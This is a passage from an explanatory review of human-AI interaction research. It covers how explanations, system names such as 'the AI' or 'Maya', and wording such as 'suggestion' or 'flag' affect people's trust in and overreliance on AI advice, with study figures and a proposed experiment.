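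Now take two people who both report a trust of 0.6. The person who saw explanations finds mazes about as hard as the average participant does, because the explanations themselves raised average trust to 0.6. The person who saw none comes from a group whose average trust is only 0.5, so this person must find mazes harder than average, with u at 0.1. In the simple model, their overreliance would be:

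With explanations: 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.31

Without explanations: 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.51

The difference is −0.20, although the true direct effect is −0.15, because the researcher has matched people on trust and so compared an average maze solver with a weaker one. If the more trusting people were instead more careful checkers, so that the extra term was −0.5u, the error would go the other way and the comparison would give −0.10. Comparing the whole groups still gives the correct total effect of −0.09, because random assignment balanced maze-solving ability between them.

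According to Imai and colleagues, such an adjustment is valid if two conditions hold, which they together call sequential ignorability. The explanation must be as good as randomly assigned, and trust must be as good as randomly assigned among people who saw the same interface and had the same measured characteristics beforehand. Randomly assigning the explanation guarantees only the first condition, and researchers cannot test the second directly from their data.

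Researchers can check how badly the assumption would have to fail to change their conclusion. Imai and colleagues do this for a trial of job-search workshops with 1,801 unemployed people. They estimate that the workshops slightly reduced depression by making people more confident about finding work. In one version of the analysis, this part of the effect was −0.014 on a scale from 1 to 5. It would disappear if the unmeasured influences on confidence and on depression had a correlation of about −0.17, so a fairly weak hidden factor could account for it.

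Adjusting for trust in the maze experiments would be especially risky, because participants rated their trust at the end. By then, any AI mistakes they had noticed could have affected both their maze answers and their trust ratings. Comparing average trust between the groups would still be valid, because that treats trust as a result of the explanation rather than holding it constant.

### Which effect a designer needs

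A designer deciding whether to add explanations to a product usually needs the total effect, because users' trust will change in response to the explanations. In the simple model, the designer should expect overreliance to fall by 9 percentage points, not by the direct effect of 15. If the explanations raised trust by 0.3 instead of 0.1, overreliance would rise by 3 points, and adding them would do harm even though the direct effect was still −0.15.

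Even a total effect measured in a plain experiment may not hold for a product with a name and a reputation. In the model with the extra term, the total effect was −0.17 when trust started at 0.3 and −0.21 when it started at 0.5. A designer would do best to test explanations in something close to the finished product.

The direct effect is more useful for working out why an explanation succeeds or fails. If extra trust is cancelling much of the benefit, the designer might keep the explanation and look for ways to make the AI seem less impressive. Dafoe and colleagues regard changes in background beliefs as a threat to the effect researchers want to measure. In their 2018 paper, Acharya and colleagues treat neither effect as the "true" one and use the difference between them to study how a cause works.

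Vasconcelos and colleagues asked whether explanations reduce overreliance by making the AI easier to check. Answering this requires the direct effect of explanations, apart from any change in trust, but their design measures the total effect under a plain presentation. If the highlighted paths raised trust, the direct effect was probably larger than the measured effect, and their conclusion still holds. If the paths lowered trust by exposing the AI's errors, some of the reduction may have come from general wariness. But wariness alone would also make people reject more of the AI's right answers, and in the hard mazes people with highlighted paths found the true exit more often.

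## Naming the system

In the maze project's pilots, naming the system affected the results. Every participant in the main experiments then saw the same plain name, "the AI", so the name cannot explain the differences between groups. It may still affect how far the findings apply to systems with other names.

### How a name can affect trust

A name can suggest how competent a system is, since most people expect more of a "trained professional" than of a "toddler". Saying that a system "decides" can also suggest that it has a mind and aims of its own. People may even feel some social obligation towards a system with a human name, and hesitate to reject advice from "Maya" that they would happily ignore from a program. Someone who accepts advice out of politeness doesn't necessarily trust the system, so a name could change how much people rely on it without changing their trust ratings.

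Researchers have varied several kinds of wording, often more than one at a time:

| Wording | Examples | What it may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Personal name | Maya, Alex, Pip | A person or character, perhaps with a gender |
| Pronoun | "she", "it" | Someone or something |
| Job role | "travel assistant" | Training, and a duty to help |
| Human-like verb | "knows", "decides" | Understanding and intention |
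| Metaphor | "toddler", "neural network" | The abilities of whatever the system is compared to |
| Technical term | "algorithm", "statistical model" | How the system works and how advanced it is |

A name probably matters most when people know little else about the system, because they have to form an opinion from whatever stands out, which is often the name. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, point out that research participants commonly have this little information. In one study they cite, participants who recorded answers to interview questions learned only that a "computer" would evaluate them. The maze experiments withheld the AI's accuracy, which may have given the name more influence at first.

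Langer and colleagues suspect that wording also helps explain why studies disagree. In one study they mention, people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, while in another, people preferred "AI technology" to humans for university admissions. But the two studies also differed in setting, so the terms can explain at most part of the disagreement.

### Ten terms for an automated system

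Langer and colleagues showed each of 397 native English speakers, mostly in Britain, one of ten terms that earlier researchers had used for automated decision systems. Participants rated how well statements such as "has intentions" or "has great capabilities" fitted the term. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for three of the six qualities measured.

| Term | Competence | Human-likeness | Familiarity |
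|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 1.97 | 3.26 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 1.82 | 3.46 |
| Computer | 4.23 | 1.65 | 4.34 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 1.76 | 3.80 |
| Decision support system | 3.45 | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| Machine learning | 3.69 | 2.09 | 2.79 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 1.90 | 2.54 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Technical system | 3.88 | 1.74 | 3.54 |

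"Artificial intelligence" scored highest of the ten terms on human-likeness, though below the middle of the scale, and third on competence. "The AI" may therefore be a poor choice for researchers who want to avoid suggesting a human-like system. Differences between the terms accounted for 44% of the variation in familiarity ratings, 18% in competence and 14% in human-likeness.

The competence questions mostly concerned general potential, such as whether the system could be used flexibly. When Langer and colleagues asked about 13 specific tasks, including forecasting the weather and diagnosing mental illness, the term made no detectable difference to how well people thought the system would do. They suggest this may be because the question asked for a comparison with humans, so people may have treated every term as meaning "not a human". Another possibility is that a name shapes people's general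 impression of a system but matters less once they have a concrete task in mind.

### A manager and six kinds of machine

In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues repeated part of a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, who had compared people's opinions of decisions by managers and by algorithms. They gave each of 622 people one of two short stories from that study. In one, Chris, a factory worker, is assigned a machine part to check based on how often different parts have broken down. In the other, Chris works at a customer service centre and is evaluated on the content and tone of his calls.

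Some participants read that a manager made the decision. Others read the same story with one of six terms for a machine in place of the manager. Participants then answered a single question, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well.

| Decision-maker | Trust in work evaluation | Trust in work assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
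| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

People trusted the manager more than any of the machines to evaluate Chris's work. "Artificial intelligence" scored lowest, 2.1 points below the manager, while "sophisticated statistical model" was 0.9 points below. The gaps were much smaller for assigning work. Four of the terms scored detectably lower than the manager, but "computer program" and "robot" did not.

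Lee used the word "algorithm" and found no detectable difference between people's trust in the algorithm and in the manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of term could decide whether a later study confirms her result. A study that used "computer program" would have confirmed it, while one that used "artificial intelligence" would have contradicted it.

The data support this conclusion less well than they may appear to. Results from the group that read "algorithm", the word Lee used, also contradicted hers, so something other than wording must have differed between the studies, even if only chance. "Computer program" was statistically indistinguishable from the manager and "artificial intelligence" was not, but the two terms did not clearly differ from each other, since the gap between them was about 0.35 points with a margin of error of roughly 0.43.

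The evidence from the evaluation story is stronger. People trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.1 points more than "artificial intelligence", after adjusting for their interest in technology, and a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But in the assignment story, the statistical model was the least trusted. Because the order changes with the story, researchers can't rank these terms by trust and pick one from the middle as neutral.

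The task affected trust more than the term did. Average trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.48 for evaluating work and 4.94 for assigning it, a larger gap than between any two machine terms in the same story. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people pay more attention to the term when a machine doing the job surprises them or makes them uneasy. Finding the exit of a maze is probably more like assigning inspections than judging someone's tone on the phone, so the label may have mattered relatively little in the maze experiments.

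All these results come from questionnaires. Participants judged a system's decisions about an imaginary employee, and nobody had to decide whether to follow its advice.

### Human-like descriptions

Even a system with a plain name can seem human if the instructions say that it "thinks" or "knows". In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), 954 people compared pairs of invented products, such as two personal assistants or two tutoring apps. The description of one product in each pair, chosen at random, used human-like language, and the other description avoided it. The human-like language presented the product as something that thinks, acts independently or communicates, or compared its parts to a brain.

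Participants chose which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, or which they thought would give its users better output. Some answered both questions. When choosing for their own use, they picked the product with the human-like description 51.0% of the time. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, assuming the choices were independent, so human-like wording made little difference on average.

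Some products were exceptions. In two experiments, each with a different kind of human-like wording, people more often chose a personal assistant when its description was human-like. With a legal product called Judy, they tended to prefer the plain description. Inie and colleagues conclude that the combination of product and wording matters more than human-like wording alone. However, they made many such comparisons, and some would probably have shown a difference by chance.

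The forced choice also limits what the experiment can show, because participants had to compare two different products and many explained their choice by the task or the risks. One participant, for instance, would sooner trust an AI to transport goods than to transport people. The product names, including human names such as Judy and Cameron, stayed the same in both versions, so the experiment did not test the effect of a personal name. The products did not exist, so participants had no output to rely on.

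Some participants did not recognise the plain wording as a description of AI. The plain version described Cameron as "powered by automatic pattern matching" instead of "powered by artificial intelligence", and one participant said they would trust it with their data more than any AI. Another preferred a legal product because they thought it did not use neural networks, but Inie and colleagues had only replaced that phrase with "weighted networks". Avoiding the term "AI" may therefore leave participants with different ideas of what they are using.

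### Labels and actual reliance

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested whether a label changes what people do with advice, which trust ratings and product choices cannot show. They gave everyone advice from the same source under different labels. Each participant worked on one of four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online post, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Participants answered on a slider before and after seeing the advice.

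The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, sometimes shifted slightly to add variety. Half the participants saw it labelled as AI advice, with a picture of a computer, and the rest as human advice, with a picture of a person. Vodrahalli and colleagues told both groups that the source was 80% accurate and gave no feedback on individual answers. The table shows how often people moved the slider by a noticeable amount after seeing the advice.

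| Task | Advice labelled human | Advice labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% |

The label changed these rates by about six percentage points in every task. The AI label made participants more likely to change their answer in three tasks and less likely in the sarcasm task, the only one where they thought people would outperform an AI. Participants who believed their adviser was the better source were also more likely to respond to its advice. This suggests that the label influenced participants mainly through their beliefs about how competent the adviser was at that task.

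Among people who changed their answers, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no detectable difference between labels in how far the answers moved. They propose that people first decide whether to use advice, then how much weight to give it, and that the label affects only the first decision. A study that reported only the average weight given to advice would combine the two decisions.

The six-point effect is fairly small, but it appeared even though everyone received the same accuracy figure. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions, this time with advice from a real AI model. The doctors changed their answers about 30% of the time under either label, but the sample was too small to rule out a six-point difference.

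Comparing "human" with "AI" cannot show what happens when an AI gets a human name. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, came closer to answering this with an experiment on 749 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played recruiters and decided which of 15 candidates to invite to interview, with help from a statistical model that was right 83% of the time.

One group received recommendations from "Maya", with a photograph of a woman and the pronoun "she". Another received them from "ZAX-D2", with a picture of a humanoid robot and the pronoun "it". For the third group, the system was called "AI" and had no picture. Across all participants, agreement with Maya was 1.9 percentage points lower than with the plain AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Sánchez Olszewski had expected people to follow Maya more. The 95% interval implied by the published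 figures runs from 4.7 points less agreement to 0.9 points more, so a substantial increase is unlikely.

Sánchez Olszewski nevertheless reports that human-like features significantly reduced agreement. That claim depends on the participants who passed both attention checks, about half the sample. Among them, agreement was 4.0 points lower with Maya than with the plain AI. But participants took these checks after seeing the name and picture, so excluding those who failed could make the groups less comparable. Agreement was also 3.6 points lower with ZAX-D2 than with the plain AI, which suggests that being human-like was not the main reason for the effect, if it is real. Since the name, pronoun and picture always changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

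Sánchez Olszewski also varied how the advice described each candidate's chances. An "80% probability of success" and a "20% probability of failure" led to similar levels of agreement.

Earlier studies gave good reason to expect that human-like features would increase trust. Sánchez Olszewski cites a 2014 experiment in which people reported more trust in a self-driving car when it had a name, a gender and a voice. In a 2012 experiment, people trusted a diabetes app more when it showed a picture of a doctor instead of gears. But the doctor's picture also suggested medical expertise, while Maya's photograph did not suggest any particular expertise in hiring.

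### Expectations before and after use

A label may have one effect before people use a system and another afterwards. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a holiday by text chat with what they believed was a bot. Trained customer-support workers wrote the replies without knowing how the researchers had described the bot to each participant, so the description could not influence the workers' behaviour.

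Before the chat, participants read that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager". Only the first two descriptions suggested competence. A fifth group saw no comparison. The first experiment's analysis included 140 people.

As expected, people told to imagine a toddler or teenager rated the bot's likely usability lower, at 2.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.10 for the two competent descriptions. After the chat, they rated its usability higher, at 4.02 compared with 3.58 for people told to imagine a professional or executive. They were also more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42). Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge a system partly by how it compares with what they expected.

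In another of their experiments, people who had not yet used the bot were more interested in trying it when its description suggested competence. So the same label may attract people to a system and later make them think less of it. These experiments measured ratings and intentions, and nobody had to accept or reject advice that might be wrong. But the results suggest that a label's effect on trust depends on how much of the system's performance people have seen. In the maze experiments, participants learned about the AI mainly through practice, so any initial expectations could change before the test began.

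The group given no description had an average expectation of 2.99, close to the 3.10 for the competent descriptions and well above the 2.41 for the others. People already expected a good deal of a bot, so leaving out the description did not produce expectations halfway between the two.

### Systems that hold a conversation

Unlike the AI in the maze experiments, many current systems write fluent replies, which can seem human whatever a researcher calls the system. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries to talk for about four minutes with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human. Even so, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it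 as conscious.

When asked what made the chatbot seem human or not, people mostly mentioned how it communicated. About 32% mentioned the flow of conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, despite its high ratings. A neutral name would not change any of these conversational features.

In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's design. The more human-like version had the name Alex or a local equivalent, a picture of a person, a more casual style and a varying response time. They separately varied how warm and sociable the chatbot was. The name and the other changes made with it raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and adding the sociable manner brought the increase to 0.39. Neither change had a detectable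 effect on how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with questions and with a trust game, in which people risk real money on how another player will behave. On both measures, human-like design choices that increased trust in some countries could reduce it in others. The game records behaviour, but risking money on a chatbot's conduct is different from accepting its answer to a problem. As with Maya, the name Alex was introduced along with other changes, so its separate effect is unknown.

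Describing a language model as a companion also changes which mental abilities people think it has, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). But believing that a chatbot has feelings doesn't necessarily make people accept its answers. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a conversational AI was and how closely it tailored its replies. Between 38% and 44% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to it. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. That link was modest and may have other causes, but it fits the labelling results of Vodrahalli and colleagues, where people's behaviour followed their beliefs about who would do the task better.

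### Is "the AI" a neutral name?

"The AI" has the advantage of being a short and familiar name for an experimental system. Participants are unlikely to mistake the system for something else, as happened with some of the plain descriptions in Inie and colleagues' study. Because the system has no personal name, gender or picture, people have little reason to feel they are turning down a person's advice. The name also resembles how people talk about these systems outside the laboratory.

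But the plain label "AI" has associations of its own. In Langer and colleagues' ratings, "artificial intelligence" seemed more human-like than nine other terms and more competent than most of them. Of the ten terms, people trusted it least to evaluate an employee, yet in the hiring experiment they agreed with "AI" at least as often as with Maya or ZAX-D2. Researchers therefore cannot assume the label is neutral, because it may raise or lower trust among all the participants who see it, depending on the task and the alternative name.

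Other terms would not be neutral either. "Computer program" sounds less human-like and more familiar than "artificial intelligence", but about as competent. "Decision support system" sounds less competent, but participants rated it almost as human-like.

Some researchers give the system a friendly name. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) is a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested whether a language model could help 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States avoid common errors of judgement. The model was Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, but participants knew it as "Pip" and could click "Chat with Pip" for help.

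One question was about a club that had already paid for a hotel meeting room when a better one became available for free. Without Pip, people were 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel when the non-refundable payment was large than when it was small. Among people who saw Pip's advice by default, the difference was 16 points. But many more people dropped out of the groups with the most contact with Pip, and BIT warns that this could have weakened or even reversed some of its results.

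Everyone with access to the model saw the same name, Pip, so BIT could compare different ways of offering the model's help without the name varying. But the comparison with people who had no AI includes any effect of the name. This is reasonable for learning how a finished product might affect people, since many commercial assistants have names. It is less suitable for finding out how people respond to the advice itself.

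The associations of any name can change. Langer and colleagues published their ratings in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their participants found "computer" and "computer program" much more familiar than "artificial intelligence". By 2025, over a billion people were using conversational AI, according to Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. If researchers now repeated the first maze study, which also dates from 2022, and still called the system "the AI", participants would probably have a different kind of system in mind than the original participants did.

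## Calling the output a suggestion

The word used for an AI's answers can indicate whether people may reject them, since people are free to turn down a suggestion but usually have to accept a decision. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues always called the AI's answers "suggestions" and stressed that participants could reject them.

### Permission and expectation

The word "suggestion" might remind people that the final choice is theirs, and it might lower their expectation that a machine will be right. These effects are separate, because who has the final choice doesn't depend on who is more likely to be right. A satnav only suggests a route, even if it is nearly always right, and players must accept a referee's decisions even though everyone expects some mistakes.

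The two effects would also produce different data. If the word mainly made people feel free to disagree, they would reject more answers from the start, both right and wrong, but their estimates of the AI's accuracy would stay the same. If it mainly lowered their expectations, they would give a lower estimate before seeing any answers, and might lose less trust when the AI first made a mistake.

In the maze experiments, any effect of the word "suggestion" on how accurate participants expected the AI to be probably faded with practice, because they learned more from watching the AI tackle the practice mazes. Practice did not replace the word's other role, as permission to disagree, in the same way. But most participants probably knew they could disagree anyway, because they chose one of four exits themselves every time.

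### The perfect automation schema

Vasconcelos and colleagues hoped the word "suggestion" would counter the perfect automation schema, the expectation that a machine will be nearly perfect. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the schema in 2002 to explain why students in their experiments said they thought more highly of an automated aid than of a human one, yet were more likely to reject good decisions from the automated aid. When people expect near perfection, a machine's errors stand out, and they may stop using it even when it is still better than they are.

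*A Framework of Automation Use*, an earlier report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), describes how such experiments worked. Students saw about 200 photographs of army terrain for three-quarters of a second each and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each answer, they saw the answer of a "contrast detector". At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons from their own answers or the detector's on ten random photographs. Of the students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. They could have been reacting harshly to the detector's errors, but they could also have had a general preference for relying on themselves.

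Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) turned the schema into a questionnaire in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. One part measures high expectations, or how well people think automation performs. The other measures all-or-none thinking, the view that a system either works perfectly or is no good. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, used automated aids that made mistakes, and reported their trust.

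High expectations and all-or-none thinking were only weakly related, so someone can expect excellent performance and still tolerate an error. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking tended to lose more trust after the aid erred, while high expectations had no significant link with the loss. This is a little surprising, because someone who expects 98% accuracy and then sees eight right answers out of ten should lower their estimate, while someone who expected 80% has no reason to. Later researchers found that the questionnaire's items were not very consistent with one another, so noisy measurement may have hidden a link.

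If Merritt and colleagues are right, a word that only lowers expectations may do little to soften people's reaction to an error. Participants would need to hear that a useful system can make occasional mistakes. Researchers could tell them this directly, but that would reveal something about the AI's accuracy, which the maze experiments were meant to withhold.

It is also unclear how common the schema is. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for three days and could switch each part between manual and automatic control. One part failed periodically, but they rarely changed their settings, even after a failure. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, says that more recent research has contradicted the earlier evidence for the schema.

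### The study cited for the word

Vasconcelos and colleagues cite the study of slow algorithms by Park and colleagues for the word "suggestions", but that study varied only the wait for the algorithm's answer, not the word used for it.

Joon Sung Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports online and in-person experiments on this question, using simple visual recognition tasks. People followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the algorithms were slower. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own method with the algorithm's. In the abstract, Park calls the outputs "advice". The study gives no evidence that the wording affects trust, and Vasconcelos and colleagues may have cited it only as an earlier example of their wording.

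No published experiment appears to have compared "suggestion" with "recommendation", "prediction" or "decision" while keeping everything else the same. Researchers must rely on studies that changed the wording along with something else, or that kept the word and changed how the output was presented.

### Recommending an action or flagging a risk

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared two styles of advice. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, with instructions to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man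 as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group had no AI. The others saw a language model's output in either a prescriptive style, which named an action ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), or a descriptive style, which named a danger ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Half of these groups had a biased model, which advised calling the police much more often when the man was African-American or Muslim.

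The table shows how strongly the model's advice to call the police affected people's choices. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 40% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 means the advice raises this to about 65%.

| Advice | Clinicians: odds ratio (95% interval) | Non-experts: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 2.87 (1.95 to 4.21) |
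| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 3.82 (2.66 to 5.48) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.73) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43) |

People followed recommendations much more than flags. For the biased model, the published intervals imply that a recommendation multiplied the odds of calling the police by about three to four times as much as a flag did, a difference too large to attribute to chance. For clinicians using the unbiased model, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

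Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. When the biased model gave recommendations, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high for African-American or Muslim men as for others. When it gave flags instead, participants again showed no detectable bias. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, fair judgement. The evidence is good for Muslim men, because the gap between recommendations and flags is larger than chance would easily explain in both groups of participants. It is weaker for African-American men, because the intervals are wide enough that recommendations and flags could have had the same effect.

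Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Non-experts seem to have largely ignored the flags from both models, which would have protected them from bias about as well as having no AI. The study measured how often people followed the model, not whether each choice was right, so it can't show whether flags helped people tell good advice from bad.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of wording. The recommendation named an action, while the flag named only a risk and left participants to work out the action. The flag groups also saw nothing when the model's answer was medical help, while the recommendation groups saw a recommendation for every call. A fair test of wording would name the same action in each version and change only how firmly it was put, for example "the model suggests calling the police" and "the model has decided that you should call the police".

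### When a suggestion is already filled in

The word "suggestion" can describe very different interfaces. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians, most of them still in medical school, mark the medical terms in patients' notes and match each one to a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The notes were full of shorthand. "MS", for instance, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or medical student.

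In the first stage, clinicians found each term themselves, and some then saw the model's list of ten possible labels. Those clinicians searched beyond the list 82% to 85% of the time when it lacked the right label, but only 17% of the time when it included it.

In the second stage, some clinicians opened notes in which the system had already marked the simpler terms and filled in a label for each. They could accept, edit or discard each suggestion. The system left the harder terms unmarked. Clinicians with suggestions found a median of 58% of these harder terms, compared with 74% for clinicians without suggestions. The gap was widest for compound terms such as "RV thrombus" (a clot in the right side of the heart), where the medians were 31% and 64% respectively.

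These groups were tiny, and only three people worked without suggestions, so the 64% is one person's score. Comparing each clinician with their own performance in the first stage is more convincing. On the harder terms, people without suggestions improved by 4% on average, while those with suggestions got worse by 12%. One clinician's score fell from 63% to 37%, though they reported having double-checked for unmarked terms.

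Overreliance usually means accepting a system's wrong answer, so missing a term when the system gave no wrong answer is not overreliance in that sense. But clinicians also accepted wrong suggestions. When the system marked the right words with the wrong label, the median clinician kept the label 17% of the time. Ten clinicians accepted "persistence", a label for mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. For one group, the system also marked words that were not medical terms, such as "sister", and that group kept a third of the wrongly marked passages.

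Levy and colleagues also tested warning marks. One group saw a red exclamation mark beside the system's low-confidence labels, which were right 70% of the time, and a star beside the others, which were right 90% of the time. The marks made no noticeable difference to how often people corrected wrong labels, and participants said they paid them little attention. But with about five people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In some 2026 conversation experiments, researchers told every participant that the adviser could be wrong, so there was no unwarned group to show whether the warning made a difference.

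The clinicians' study never varied the word "suggestion", so its results can't be used to compare the word's effect with that of presentation. They do show that people can defer to a system whose outputs are plainly optional and take one click to reject. Pre-filling an answer makes accepting it the easiest option, and marking some terms draws attention away from the rest.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called the AI's output a suggestion in several versions of an interface that showed it at different times. In one version, people had to click "See AI's suggestion". In another, they answered before seeing it, and in a third, they waited 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, such interventions reduced overreliance but also made people accept fewer right answers.

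Dzindolet and colleagues report a similar contrast from their soldier-spotting task. When students saw the detector's answer before giving their own, they were wrong in 27% of the cases where it was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, so following bad advice was a more common problem than rejecting good advice. When students answered first, most later refused to rely on a detector that was better than they were. The two experiments measured reliance differently, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

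Even the way text appears on the screen can affect people's opinion of it. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that chatbot users judged answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when the same answers appeared gradually. Longer waits while an answer was appearing had no detectable net effect on users' votes. Votes measure which answers people like, which may not be the ones they would act on.

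An interface can steer people without recommending anything in words. Dzindolet and colleagues describe how, in 1995, the crew of an airliner approaching Cali in Colombia searched the flight computer for a navigation beacon. The computer listed possible matches, and their order made the first one the obvious choice. The crew picked it, but that beacon was near Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain.

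### The word as a treatment

Calling an output a suggestion may also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to trust. People could take the word, and especially a reminder that they can say no, as an invitation to reject some of the answers. They would then accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, even if they thought the AI was excellent.

The word "suggestion" may also make people feel more responsible for mistakes, because it implies that the choice was theirs, whereas they could blame the AI for a wrong "decision". This would be a particular problem for the maze experiments. If people care more about mistakes they feel responsible for, the word increases the benefit of checking, which is one of the things Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted to control.

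Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to see, from cues that psychologists call demand characteristics. A participant who hears repeatedly that the AI's suggestions can be rejected may conclude that the researchers want people to catch its mistakes. In most of the maze studies, people earned the same amount whatever they answered, so a wish to help the researchers could have influenced them more than if their pay had depended on their answers.

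Everyone in the maze experiments got the same wording, but it could still change the size of the difference between groups. Suppose people try to check the AI's answer in 40% of hard mazes and otherwise accept it, and that checking reveals a wrong answer 90% of the time with a highlighted path but only 50% of the time without one, because people get lost. Overreliance is then 64% with the path and 80% without it, a gap of 16 percentage points. If the reminder makes people check 60% of mazes, the figures become 46% and 70%, and the gap grows to 24 points because people use the explanation more often, even though it is no better than before.

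Other words would have similar problems. "Recommendation" implies that the AI favours an option, "prediction" sounds odd for the exit of a maze, and "decision" implies that the choice has already been made. "Suggestion" was at least accurate, since participants had the final say. Researchers who use it still need to report their exact instructions, because mentioning the word once may affect participants differently from repeatedly reminding them that they can refuse.

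### An experiment on the word

Researchers could test the word's effect by randomly assigning people to read "The AI's suggestion is exit C", or the same sentence with "recommendation", "prediction" or "decision". Half of each group would also get a reminder that they can choose a different exit. This would separate the effect of the word from the effect of explicit permission to choose differently, since the maze experiments always gave both together. The position, timing and appearance of the answer would stay the same.

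The quality of the advice also has to vary. Everyone would see both right and wrong answers, and the AI would be right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% for the rest. A useful wording would make people more sceptical mainly when the AI is wrong. Researchers would ask participants to estimate the AI's accuracy before the first maze and again after its first error. Asking might itself make people more suspicious, so only a randomly chosen half would be asked.

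To measure the effect of guessing the study's purpose, researchers could tell one extra group outright that they expect people to reject many of the AI's answers. If even this open hint barely changed behaviour, the much weaker hint in the word "suggestion" would be unlikely to matter. The possible explanations predict different results:

| What "suggestion" mainly does | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Further evidence |
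|---|---|---|---|
| Invites rejection | Fewer | Fewer | Accuracy estimates stay the same |
| Makes people check | Fewer | About as many | People take longer over each maze |
| Lowers expectations | Fewer at first | Fewer at first | First accuracy estimate is lower, and the effect fades with practice |
| Hints at the researchers' hopes | Fewer | Probably fewer | The open hint has a similar but larger effect |

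The experiment would have to be large. In the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, labelling advice as "AI" instead of "human" changed behaviour by about six percentage points, and changing "recommendation" to "suggestion" is unlikely to have a larger effect. If participants' individual rates of overreliance have a standard deviation of 35 points, researchers would need about 530 people per word for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference. The first maze study had only 340 people in total. Testing whether the word changes the effect of an explanation by six points would take about four times as many people as comparing the two words.

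## Withholding feedback on each answer

Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback during the maze test because people who see an AI make a mistake may rely on it differently afterwards. With feedback, each participant's results would depend partly on when the AI made its mistakes.

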